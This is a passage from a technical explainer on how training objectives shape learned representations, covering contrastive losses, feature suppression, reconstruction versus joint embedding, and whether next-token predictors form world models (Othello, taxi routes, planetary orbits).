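Many of these effects come from having to rebuild the whole input. Kalinin compares the VAE with deep kernel learning, in which a network assigns codes to inputs and a statistical model predicts a measured property of each input from the values measured for inputs with nearby codes. Deep kernel learning has no decoder, so the code does not have to preserve details irrelevant to the property. It also has no prior to keep the codes within a fixed region. Two classes with the same value of the property can merge without making the predictions worse, however different they look, while classes with clearly different values tend to move apart.

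Kalinin trained both kinds of model on the same handwritten digits. The VAE grouped the images largely by digit. A model trained to predict the amount of ink, measured as the average pixel intensity, arranged the images almost along a line, placing different digits with similar amounts of ink next to each other. Another model, trained to predict an arbitrary number assigned to each digit, formed tight groups by digit and dropped much of the variation in handwriting.

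Kalinin used a hybrid objective that rewarded both reconstruction and the prediction of ink. Giving more weight to prediction made images with neighbouring codes more alike in ink. With enough weight on prediction, the digits became harder to tell apart and the reconstructions got worse. This pattern held on average over five random seeds.

In the medical scan example, a model trained to predict illness would keep the first measurement and could ignore the brightness. The clinic would first have to diagnose enough patients to train the model, and its code might be useless for other purposes, such as finding scanners that overexpose images.

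## Objectives that say which examples belong together

Many objectives use only information about which examples belong together. The designer specifies this, and training gives those examples similar representations without requiring the model to reconstruct its input. For example, a clinic can identify which scans came from the same patient even if it doesn't know which patients are ill.

### One formula for many methods

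Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, showed that more than 20 well-known methods fit a single formula. Their framework, Information Contrastive Learning (I-Con), uses two probability distributions for each example i. The target distribution p(j|i) is the probability of picking example j as a neighbour of i, and the designer usually fixes it in advance. The model's distribution q(j|i) comes from its representations, and is higher the more similar the representations of i and j are. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, averaged over all examples:

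D(p‖q) = Σⱼ p(j|i) · ln( p(j|i) / q(j|i) )

The divergence D(p‖q) is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Each term has the weight p(j|i), so missing a true neighbour raises the divergence more than adding a false one, and the order of the two distributions matters. If p gives two examples ½ each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then D(p‖q) is 0.51, but D(q‖p) is 0.37. The variational autoencoder's loss applies the same measure to bell curves.

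Four pictures show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. If p pairs them by colour, the red circle's only neighbour is the red square, so the sum has a single term, −ln q, for the red square. A map that groups the pictures by colour might give the red square a probability of 0.9 and the two blue shapes 0.05 each, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A map that groups them by shape would give 0.9 to the blue circle and 0.05 to the red square, for a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.0. Each map has the same loss on the other three pictures, so these are also the average losses. If p pairs the pictures by shape instead, the two losses swap.

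The target can also include both relations. If p assigns ½ to the picture of the same colour and ½ to the picture of the same shape, each of these maps has a loss of 0.86. The loss is only 0.05 for a map that places the pictures at the corners of a square, assigning 0.475 to each adjacent picture and 0.05 to the opposite one. With this target, the best map keeps both colour and shape.

The table shows how the choice of p and q produces some familiar methods.

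| Method | Neighbours according to p | Neighbours according to q |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, which draws flat maps of complex data | Examples close together in the original data | Points close together on the map |
| k-means, which sorts data into k groups | Examples close together in the original data | Examples in the same group |
| Contrastive learning | Altered copies of the same example | Examples with similar representations |
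| Image–text matching, as in the model CLIP | An image and its own caption | An image and a caption with similar representations |
| Supervised classification | An example and its correct class | An example and a class with similar vectors |

Some methods fit less neatly than the table suggests. For k-means, Alshammari and colleagues had to swap the two distributions in the divergence and add a term that depends on how spread out the groups are. Principal component analysis fits only as a limiting case, in which the distance that counts as close under q becomes infinite.

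The framework also led to a new way to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 groups without labels. With the largest of three pretrained networks, the method put 67.5% of the photographs in the right group. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 60.2%, and a version of the new method without its main additions reached 65.7%.

The KL divergence may not be essential. *Beyond I-Con* (Shone, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with other measures of the difference between p and q. Total variation, one of these measures, raised accuracy on the same grouping task to 68.4% with the largest network but lowered it from 57.8% to 55.9% with the smallest. Shone and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence can crowd groups together, because its penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero for a true neighbour.

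### The InfoNCE loss, term by term

Contrastive learning trains a model on positive pairs, which are two examples that it should represent alike, and on negatives, which are usually other examples drawn at random. The most common loss is InfoNCE. For an example x, its partner x⁺ and m negatives, it is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the inner product of the representations of x and x⁺, and s₁ to sₘ are the inner products of the representation of x with those of the negatives. The encoder scales every representation to length one, so these similarities lie between −1 and 1. The exponentials make them positive, and the fraction is the model's probability of picking the partner from m + 1 candidates. Its negative logarithm is the same loss as in the four-picture example.

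The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. When τ is 0.5, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.7, but when τ is 0.05, it is 55 times as likely. At a low temperature, training therefore concentrates on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the partner.

The logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

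L = −s⁺/τ + ln( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ) )

*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) credits this split to Wang and Isola, who called the parts alignment and uniformity. The alignment part falls as partners move together, and the uniformity part falls as examples spread out. Without the uniformity part, the encoder could align all partners perfectly by giving every input the same representation. The uniformity part makes that solution no better than guessing, with a loss of ln 256, or about 5.5, when there are 255 negatives.

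Suppose the four pictures form positive pairs by colour, and the encoder places the red pair at one point of a circle and the blue pair at the opposite point. Then s⁺ is 1 and the other similarities are −1. At a temperature of 0.69, the partner's probability is 0.9, as before. At 0.2, the loss is below 0.0001, so also learning to tell circles from squares could barely reduce it.

Some random negatives belong to the same class as x, and the loss pushes them away from x anyway. In a collection with ten equally common classes, this happens with about one negative in ten. In *Information Contrastive Learning (I-Con)*, Alshammari and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the target p with (1 − α)p + α/N, which spreads a fraction α of the target evenly over all N candidates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, setting α to 0.2 raised the accuracy of a simple classifier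 that looks up the nearest representations from 80% to 84%. With α = 0.6 it reached 86%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs, fell from 40% to 30%.

### Augmentations and the differences they remove

Contrastive learning needs no labels if a program can make its own positive pairs. SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, takes two random crops of a photograph and randomly distorts the colours of each. These alterations are called augmentations. The two versions differ in position and colour, but the model is trained to give them similar representations, so the designer chooses which differences to treat as irrelevant by choosing the augmentations. Researchers call the properties that stay the same "content" and those that change "style".

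A poor choice of pairs gives the model an easy way to match them. Two crops of the same photograph usually contain similar colours, so an encoder can often match them by colour alone. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, note that SimCLR learns significantly worse representations without colour distortion.

The later task determines which differences are irrelevant. In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) point out that colour helps to identify bird species and brightness helps to tell the time of day, yet standard augmentations change both. They also doubt that researchers want a representation that ignores these properties. Anyone who wanted to ignore hue could convert every photograph to greyscale, but this is uncommon. Repeated changes in brightness eventually turn any photograph black or white, so a representation that ignored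 them completely could not distinguish any two photographs.

### When pairs identify the causes

Positive pairs can provide some of the information about the data's underlying causes that is missing from the data alone. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes two sets of conditions under which they do.

Under the first, the latent variables form a point drawn evenly from the surface of a sphere, and the partner is a second point drawn from a cloud of known shape around the first. The same unknown function turns both points into observations. With unlimited negatives, an encoder that minimises the loss recovers the points up to a rotation or reflection. The loss must measure similarity in a way that matches the shape of the cloud, so the designer has to know how the pairs arose. The remaining rotation could still replace size and brightness with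 the mixtures u and v from the previous section.

The second result divides the hidden variables into content, which partners always share, and style, in which every variable has some chance of changing between partners. If the designer knows how many content variables there are, the encoder recovers the content as a block and drops the style, even if the content influences the style. For example, if the augmentations change an object's brightness but never its size, the encoder keeps the size and drops the brightness. The augmentations act like the intervention on the lamp in the previous section.

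Real pairs may not vary enough for the first result to hold. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that recovery up to rotation requires a "diversity condition" on the distribution of partners around each latent point. If the pairs violate it, the loss can favour representations that distort the latent geometry. An adapted version of InfoNCE fixes this problem with the loss, but training may still produce a distorted representation.

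### When an easy feature crowds out the rest

Partners often share several features, and any one of them may be enough to match the pair. Chen and colleagues tested such a case by pasting handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs. They copied one digit to nine fixed places on each photograph, so both of its altered versions showed the same digit and object. A single digit image shared by the whole collection would not help to match pairs. As the team used more distinct digit images, the learned features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. They call this feature suppression. The digits had little effect on a network trained with object labels.

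Another experiment placed two digits on a blank canvas and varied the size of the second. When both were 20 pixels wide, a classifier using SimCLR's features recognised the first digit 98.7% of the time. When the second digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. A lower temperature helped, but accuracy still fell to 39.9%. A network trained with labels stayed at 99%.

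The team also added a random binary code to each image, which the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning about the image itself. Ten bits allow 1,024 codes, so in a batch of 256 images about 78% have a code that no other image shares, and the model can match the two augmented versions of each of those images from the code alone. Each extra bit doubles the number of codes, so the batch would have to double to keep the task as hard. The code had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which still had to rebuild the picture.

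Robinson, Sun and colleagues showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) that better optimisation would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose every picture has a hue and an orientation, each spread evenly around a circle, and the representation is also a point on a circle. An encoder that outputs only the hue puts partners exactly together and spreads the pictures evenly, and so does one that outputs only the orientation. Both therefore have the lowest possible loss. They also prove that the same can happen with any number of such features.

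They then trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the matching task harder, with a lower temperature or with negatives more similar to x, reversed the pattern. If every candidate is red, the encoder cannot use colour to find the partner, so it has to use something else. But they also proved that an encoder trained only on sets of candidates that share a colour will discard colour when it minimises the loss.

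To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues lowered the partner's similarity score by a fixed amount during training and raised the negatives' scores. Matching on one easy feature then no longer gave such a low loss. Combining this modified loss with the ordinary one improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

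### What later work changed

Both studies relied heavily on artificial images, and both treated augmentations mainly as a way to remove unwanted features. In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues found that augmentations can also help an encoder learn more than one feature. They trained a second network to alter images so that matching became as hard as possible, within a limit on the size of the changes. On photographs overlaid with digits, this network often scribbled over the digits, yet the encoder learned both the objects and the digits better than it did with standard augmentations. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 69.3% on the objects and from 86.7% to 94.3% on the digits. The encoder could not depend on the digits because they were sometimes unreadable, but it saw enough readable ones to learn them too. With letters instead of digits, however, accuracy on the objects was lower than with standard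 augmentations, at 71.9% compared with 74.8%.

In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) found suppression in ordinary training data, using a model that matches sound recordings with text. Adding a large amount of speech to the model's training data raised its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in speech from 35% to 21%.

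Tonmoy gave the model extra training on 29,428 clips from collections already used to train it, choosing clips whose captions mentioned emotions or sounds such as laughter, but emotion accuracy did not change. The model can match a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" to its clip by the ducks alone, without learning what yelling sounds like, because few other captions mention ducks. Training on a quarter as many clips, in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences with different emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 51% but lowered keyword accuracy to 85%, a trade-off like the one Robinson and colleagues had described.

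The two sets of clips also differed in sound, so Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings and changed only the captions. Replacing 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice raised emotion accuracy from 22% to 31%, with similar results in three training runs. Grouping clips with similar captions in the same batch did not help, because the captions still differed in their details. On a second test, of improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%. The earlier comparisons were single runs, and the main test resembled the successful training set, since its actors also repeated fixed sentences. Still, the experiment with new captions is good evidence that extra training on examples of a feature is not enough for a model to learn that feature if it can match the pairs without using it.

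Researchers are still working on feature suppression. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the altered versions of each image as a small class, and maximise the variation between these classes relative to the variation within them. They report better results than earlier methods that don't use labels, both in simulations and in diagnosing a rare leukaemia from images of blood cells. The final medical test had only 24 patients, so one more or one fewer correct diagnosis would change the accuracy by about four percentage points.

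### What class labels erase

Class labels specify much larger groups than augmentations do. In supervised contrastive learning, p gives every other example in a class of K members the same probability, 1/(K − 1). The loss is lowest when q does the same, so differences within the class become a source of error.

Suppose the class "dog" contains two photographs of terriers and one of a poodle. For the first terrier, p assigns ½ to the other terrier and ½ to the poodle. A model that places the terriers closer together might assign 0.7 to the other terrier and 0.3 to the poodle, which gives a loss of 0.087. A model that represents all three dogs identically assigns ½ to each, which gives a loss of zero. Researchers call this erasure of differences within a class "class collapse", and *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) studies it together with feature suppression.

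Ordinary classification penalises such differences less directly. The model compares each photograph with one learned vector per class, so keeping information about breeds neither raises nor lowers the loss if the class scores stay the same.

Contrastive learning without labels can come close to grouping by class. If a collection has 1,000 equally common classes, about 999 out of 1,000 random negatives belong to a different class from x, so the loss rarely pushes members of the same class apart. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that the objectives with and without labels are approximately the same. Without labels, however, each positive pair comes from a single photograph, so the loss never directly pulls photographs of two different dogs together.

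### Rebuilding the input or comparing representations

Contrastive learning is a joint-embedding method. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out when such methods recover the useful part of the data and when rebuilding the input works better. Its proofs cover linear models, which use only weighted sums. In the reconstruction version, the model receives an altered input and rebuilds the original. In the joint-embedding version, it gives two altered copies similar representations, and a constraint keeps the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated.

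The data consist of independent components, some useful and some irrelevant. Let v be a component's variance in the data and a the variance that the augmentations add to it. With room for only k components, each method keeps the k with the highest scores:

reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

joint embedding: v / (v + a)

The joint-embedding score is the share of the component's variation that comes from the data rather than the augmentations. The reconstruction score depends on the units of measurement, as principal component analysis does, but the joint-embedding score does not.

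Suppose a useful component of a medical scan has a variance of 4, and the augmentations add another 4. It scores 16/8 = 2 for reconstruction and 4/8 = 0.5 for joint embedding. Suppose the scan's brightness, which is irrelevant, has a variance of 1 and the augmentations do not change it. It then scores 1 under both methods. If there is room for only one component, reconstruction keeps the useful one, while joint embedding keeps the brightness because it is identical in both copies.

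If the brightness has a variance of 100 instead, its reconstruction score is 100 and its joint-embedding score is still 1, so both methods keep the wrong component. The designer can correct this by varying the brightness in the augmentations. Joint embedding switches to the useful component once the augmentations add a variance of more than 100 to the brightness, while reconstruction switches only when they add more than 4,900.

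More generally, Van Assel and colleagues describe the augmentations as adding α² times the irrelevant component's own variance, on top of any other alterations. In this example, joint embedding needs α² to exceed 1, however much the brightness varies. Reconstruction needs α² to exceed v/2 − 1, where v is the variance of the brightness. The two thresholds are equal when v is 4, the variance of the useful component. Reconstruction has the lower threshold when v is below 4, and joint embedding has the lower one when v is above 4.

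More scans would not change any of these scores. In the same linear setting, a model trained with labels and enough data learns to ignore brightness, whatever the augmentations, because the same diagnosis appears in its training data at many levels of brightness.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of pixelation, random noise or blur. From the mildest to the most severe level, average accuracy fell by 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, which rebuilds hidden parts of an image, and by 10.5% and 12.4% for the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL. This agrees with the theory, but the test does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the three methods differ in other ways too, and blur and pixelation destroy useful detail as well as adding irrelevant variation.

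Designers rarely know how much of the variation in their data is irrelevant. Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding when the irrelevant variation may be large, as in photographs with busy backgrounds or cell measurements that differ from batch to batch. They recommend reconstruction when it is small and nobody knows which augmentations would suit the data.

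## Objectives that predict what comes next

Joint embedding and reconstruction both depend on someone's judgement about which variation matters. When data come in a sequence, such as text, the moves of a game or a planet's successive positions, the rule can instead be that a detail matters if it changes what comes next. Most language models learn by this rule.

### The next-token loss

A language model reads a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, … and gives a probability to every token that might follow. For a sequence of T tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

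L = −(1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here t runs from 1 to T − 1, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Each term is a negative logarithm, as in InfoNCE, but the candidates are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose "tea" follows "a cup of" 70% of the time and "coffee" follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.69, and an overconfident one that gives 90% to "tea" and 10% to "coffee" has a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and it can't fall to zero while the next word is uncertain.

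A predictive loss doesn't reward a model for storing details that are irrelevant to the rest of the sequence. For example, if a letter writer picks black or blue ink at random, a model that predicts the words on the second page can discard the colour, whereas an autoencoder that reconstructs a scan of the first page has to store it.

### When two states allow the same next moves

A walker moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. At each turn, the walker steps left, steps right or stays put, choosing at random among the moves that the walls allow. The data consist only of these moves.

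In cells 2, 3 and 4, all three moves are equally likely, so a model that merges these cells still predicts the next move as well as possible. But the cells differ in which sequences of two moves they allow. The walker can take two steps left from cell 3 or 4, but not from cell 2, because the first step takes it to the wall. Likewise, it can take two steps right from cell 2 or 3, but not from cell 4.

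A model that had really lost track of the cell would make worse predictions at that point. In the long run, the walker is equally often in each of the three middle cells. After a step left from one of them, the average loss on the next move would be 1.07 for this model, compared with 0.96 for a model that had kept track of the cell. Training counts this later move too, so the loss as a whole does favor a model that distinguishes the cells.

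Whether the model has to carry the distinction forward depends on its architecture. A recurrent network passes one summary from step to step and can't recover anything the summary omits. A transformer can use all the earlier moves to work out the cell again when it matters, so its final vector for the current step can merge the three cells without making later predictions worse. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector used for each prediction lacks information about the more distant future.

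They proved the same for models that predict several future tokens separately. Suppose the next two tokens are 00 or 11 after one history, and 01 or 10 after another, with equal probability. After either history, each token on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that predicts the two positions separately can represent both histories the same way, even though they never lead to the same pair.

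Two different game states can allow the same legal moves for many turns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model can therefore be right about legal moves in nearly every position without tracking the board, although it would have to track the board to be right in every position.

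### Beliefs about a hidden state

Often the tokens so far do not settle which state the source is in. The best a predictor can do is to hold a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, and to update it with every token. If ηᵢ is the current probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the chance that state i emits token x and moves to state j, then the new probability of state j is

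η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢ · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x) is the overall probability of seeing x.

Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Someone who starts listening midway and hears "01" knows that the random bit comes next. Someone who hears "10" cannot tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. Both listeners should give the next bit an even chance of being 0. But for the bit after that, the first listener can be sure of a 0, while the second should give it a probability of one quarter. Their belief states differ although their next-token predictions are the same.

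In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which are sources of this kind. One process had three hidden states, so each belief about the current state was a point in a triangle, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. The possible beliefs formed a fractal. The team found the same fractal when they fitted a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the correct beliefs.

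The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared for inputs the team had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone does not produce the fractal.

A second process emitted two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed. Like the three-word pattern that co-occurrence counts miss, it has no correlation between any two bits. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. The transformer kept distinctions between these states that it didn't need to predict the next bit. Distances between its representations closely followed distances between the belief states, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for) of 0.95, but only loosely followed differences in next-bit odds, with an R²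 of 0.31.

These distinctions appeared only when the team combined the activity of all the layers, not in the final layer or any other single layer. The corridor example suggests this result, since the final vector can merge states as long as the information needed to predict later tokens is available elsewhere.

The sources had at most five hidden states, and the team did not show that the transformers used the beliefs to make predictions. The loss also does not require the beliefs to be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task without representing them that way. The objective still seems to account for the general result, because *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks show the same geometry.

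Evidence from larger models is more limited. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in realistic text and found that a language model tracked the belief state. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for belief states that nobody had planted. The search found 13 groups of features with a suitable shape, but a prediction test and an intervention on the model agreed for only one of them.

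### Boards inside Othello models

In a game with no hidden information, the moves so far determine the board, so the belief state is the board. A model that predicts moves well enough should therefore learn to represent it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello, which is played on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

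The team trained a transformer on 20 million randomly generated games. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no rules and no picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another model on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

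They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity. A small nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the probe was applied to an untrained transformer. They also changed the model's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. This could shift the model's predictions to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is evidence that the model uses this representation of the board.

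Linear probes had failed, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work when classifying each disc as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move, instead of black or white. This coding suits the objective because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and found that they learned similar features of the board. Other follow-up studies make the state of the game harder to infer. In *MetaOthello* (2026), the same moves lead to different boards under different sets of rules, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses poker, where players cannot see all the cards.

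### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model may lack a coherent world model even when a probe can read its current state. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The team then tested the models on pairs of different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, so the same continuations were legal after both. The models often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. On a scale where 1 means no such errors, a model trained on random routes scored 0.5, and one trained on shortest routes scored 0.1.

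Replacing 1% of the turns with random legal detours reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-route model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were detours. Similarly, the Othello model trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly.

These models all had the same objective, so the data explains much of the difference. Drivers who always take the shortest route approach an intersection from few directions and rarely have to recover from a wrong turn. A model can predict their turns almost perfectly without learning that an unusual approach leads to the same intersection.

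### The inductive bias probe

A model's predictions on its training task may not reveal which structure it will rely on for a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested which structure trained models rely on when they learn a new task from a few examples. They call the procedure an inductive bias probe, though unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the model's representations.

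1. Give each of the five cells a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 sequences of moves and label each with the label of the cell where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The first measure, the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB), is the share of pairs of sequences ending in the same state that receive the same prediction. If the walker starts in cell 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both end in cell 2, so a model that has learned the corridor should give them the same prediction. The second measure, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB), is the share of pairs ending in different states that receive different predictions. Before any rescaling, a model that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescaled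 both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The table compares models trained to predict moves with untrained models of the same design. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Model | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
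| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The trained models' top predictions were nearly always legal in both settings. In the corridor, training made all of them better at respecting state, but the transformer did worst. In Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

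The errors followed the pattern expected from the corridor example. For pairs of different Othello boards, the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. All five architectures tested showed this gap in both settings. Models fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced boards that contained errors but still had the right set of legal moves.

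Despite these scores, the transformer trained on moves must have learned a good deal about the board. In another test, the team fine-tuned models to report which colour had more discs, and this transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained one. The inductive bias probe measures which distinctions a model falls back on when it has only 100 examples, and a model can contain others. The Othello version was also narrow, with 210 openings of ten moves each. All were reorderings of the same moves, so that a model could not score well just by recognising reorderings.

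### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Its predictions on new solar systems were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

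The team then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. On our own solar system, it received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of this test, a program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Another involved sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

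Part of this test is hard because a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, F/m₁ = Gm₂/r², and so has almost no effect on its path. No model could learn m₁ from such paths. The team allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's paths, but the formula was still wrong, this time F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

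This model learned to predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. The experiment does not show whether next-token prediction was the cause, since the team's choice of architecture or position encoding could also have been responsible.

### Bins, noise and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined those other choices, starting with the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, each bin has its own random vector, so the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

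Liu and colleagues tested how well the trained model's bin vectors captured position by looking for a direction in them that matched the true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86. The vectors captured the rough layout of space but scrambled the detail, so a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. They call this a deal breaker, because a model that cannot measure distance cannot compute a force that depends on it. That may be too strong, since they looked only for a linear map, and the model's accurate predictions suggest that it could recover finer positions in some other way.

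Using fewer bins improves the map without any change to the objective. In a simpler experiment with waves, the map's error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. With ten times as many bins, it would take about 14 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The team then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and trained the model to minimise squared error. At first the model generated long paths badly, because each prediction became part of the next input and small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The team added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates gave more accurate paths than bins at every data size tested. The comparison changed both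 the input format and the loss function, so it cannot separate their effects.

Even then, linear probes found that the model mainly represented the geometry of the ellipse rather than forces, until the team shortened its context (the number of past positions it could see).

| Positions the model can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

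The short context works because of the form of Newton's laws. For small time steps, the next position is approximately twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. The falling stone from the first section had fallen 5 metres after one second and 20 after two. It accelerates at 10 metres per second per second, so the next value is 2 × 20 − 5 + 10 = 45. A model given two positions can easily calculate the first two terms, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which for a planet depends on the force. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

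The loss does not directly reward a model for using forces rather than an ellipse. In a plane, a planet's position and velocity and the sun's mass make up five numbers, and so do the ellipse's size, shape and tilt, the planet's place on it and the length of its year. If all the planets circle the same way, each set can be calculated from the other, so both give the same predictions. This is the same problem as choosing between size and brightness and their mixtures u and v. Liu and colleagues found that models with long contexts predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An objective that rewards only accuracy would therefore favour the ellipse whenever the architecture allows it.

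Liu and colleagues' solution would not carry over directly to the original data. Their sun always had the same mass, but in Vafa and colleagues' simulations the sun's mass varied tenfold. That mass cannot be calculated from two positions, because measuring the acceleration takes three. Liu and colleagues also trained on one planet at a time and used a single time interval, while the original experiment used two.

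The two papers also measured different things. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which can show that a force is readable from a model's activity, subject to limits that a later section covers. Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe, which measures whether the model would rely on the force when learning a new task. Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces under the right conditions, but such a model could still fail in the way Vafa and colleagues reported.

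### Training to predict further ahead

Changing the objective is a natural remedy if one-step prediction lets a model merge states. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept the next-token loss and added a second task. A small network must predict the transformer's next internal vector from its current vector and the next token. In the corridor, a model that gave cells 2 and 3 the same vector would fail at this task, because the same vector and the same step left would have to predict two different results, one at the wall and one away from it. Teoh and colleagues proved that a model that does both tasks perfectly has a belief state in its final vector.

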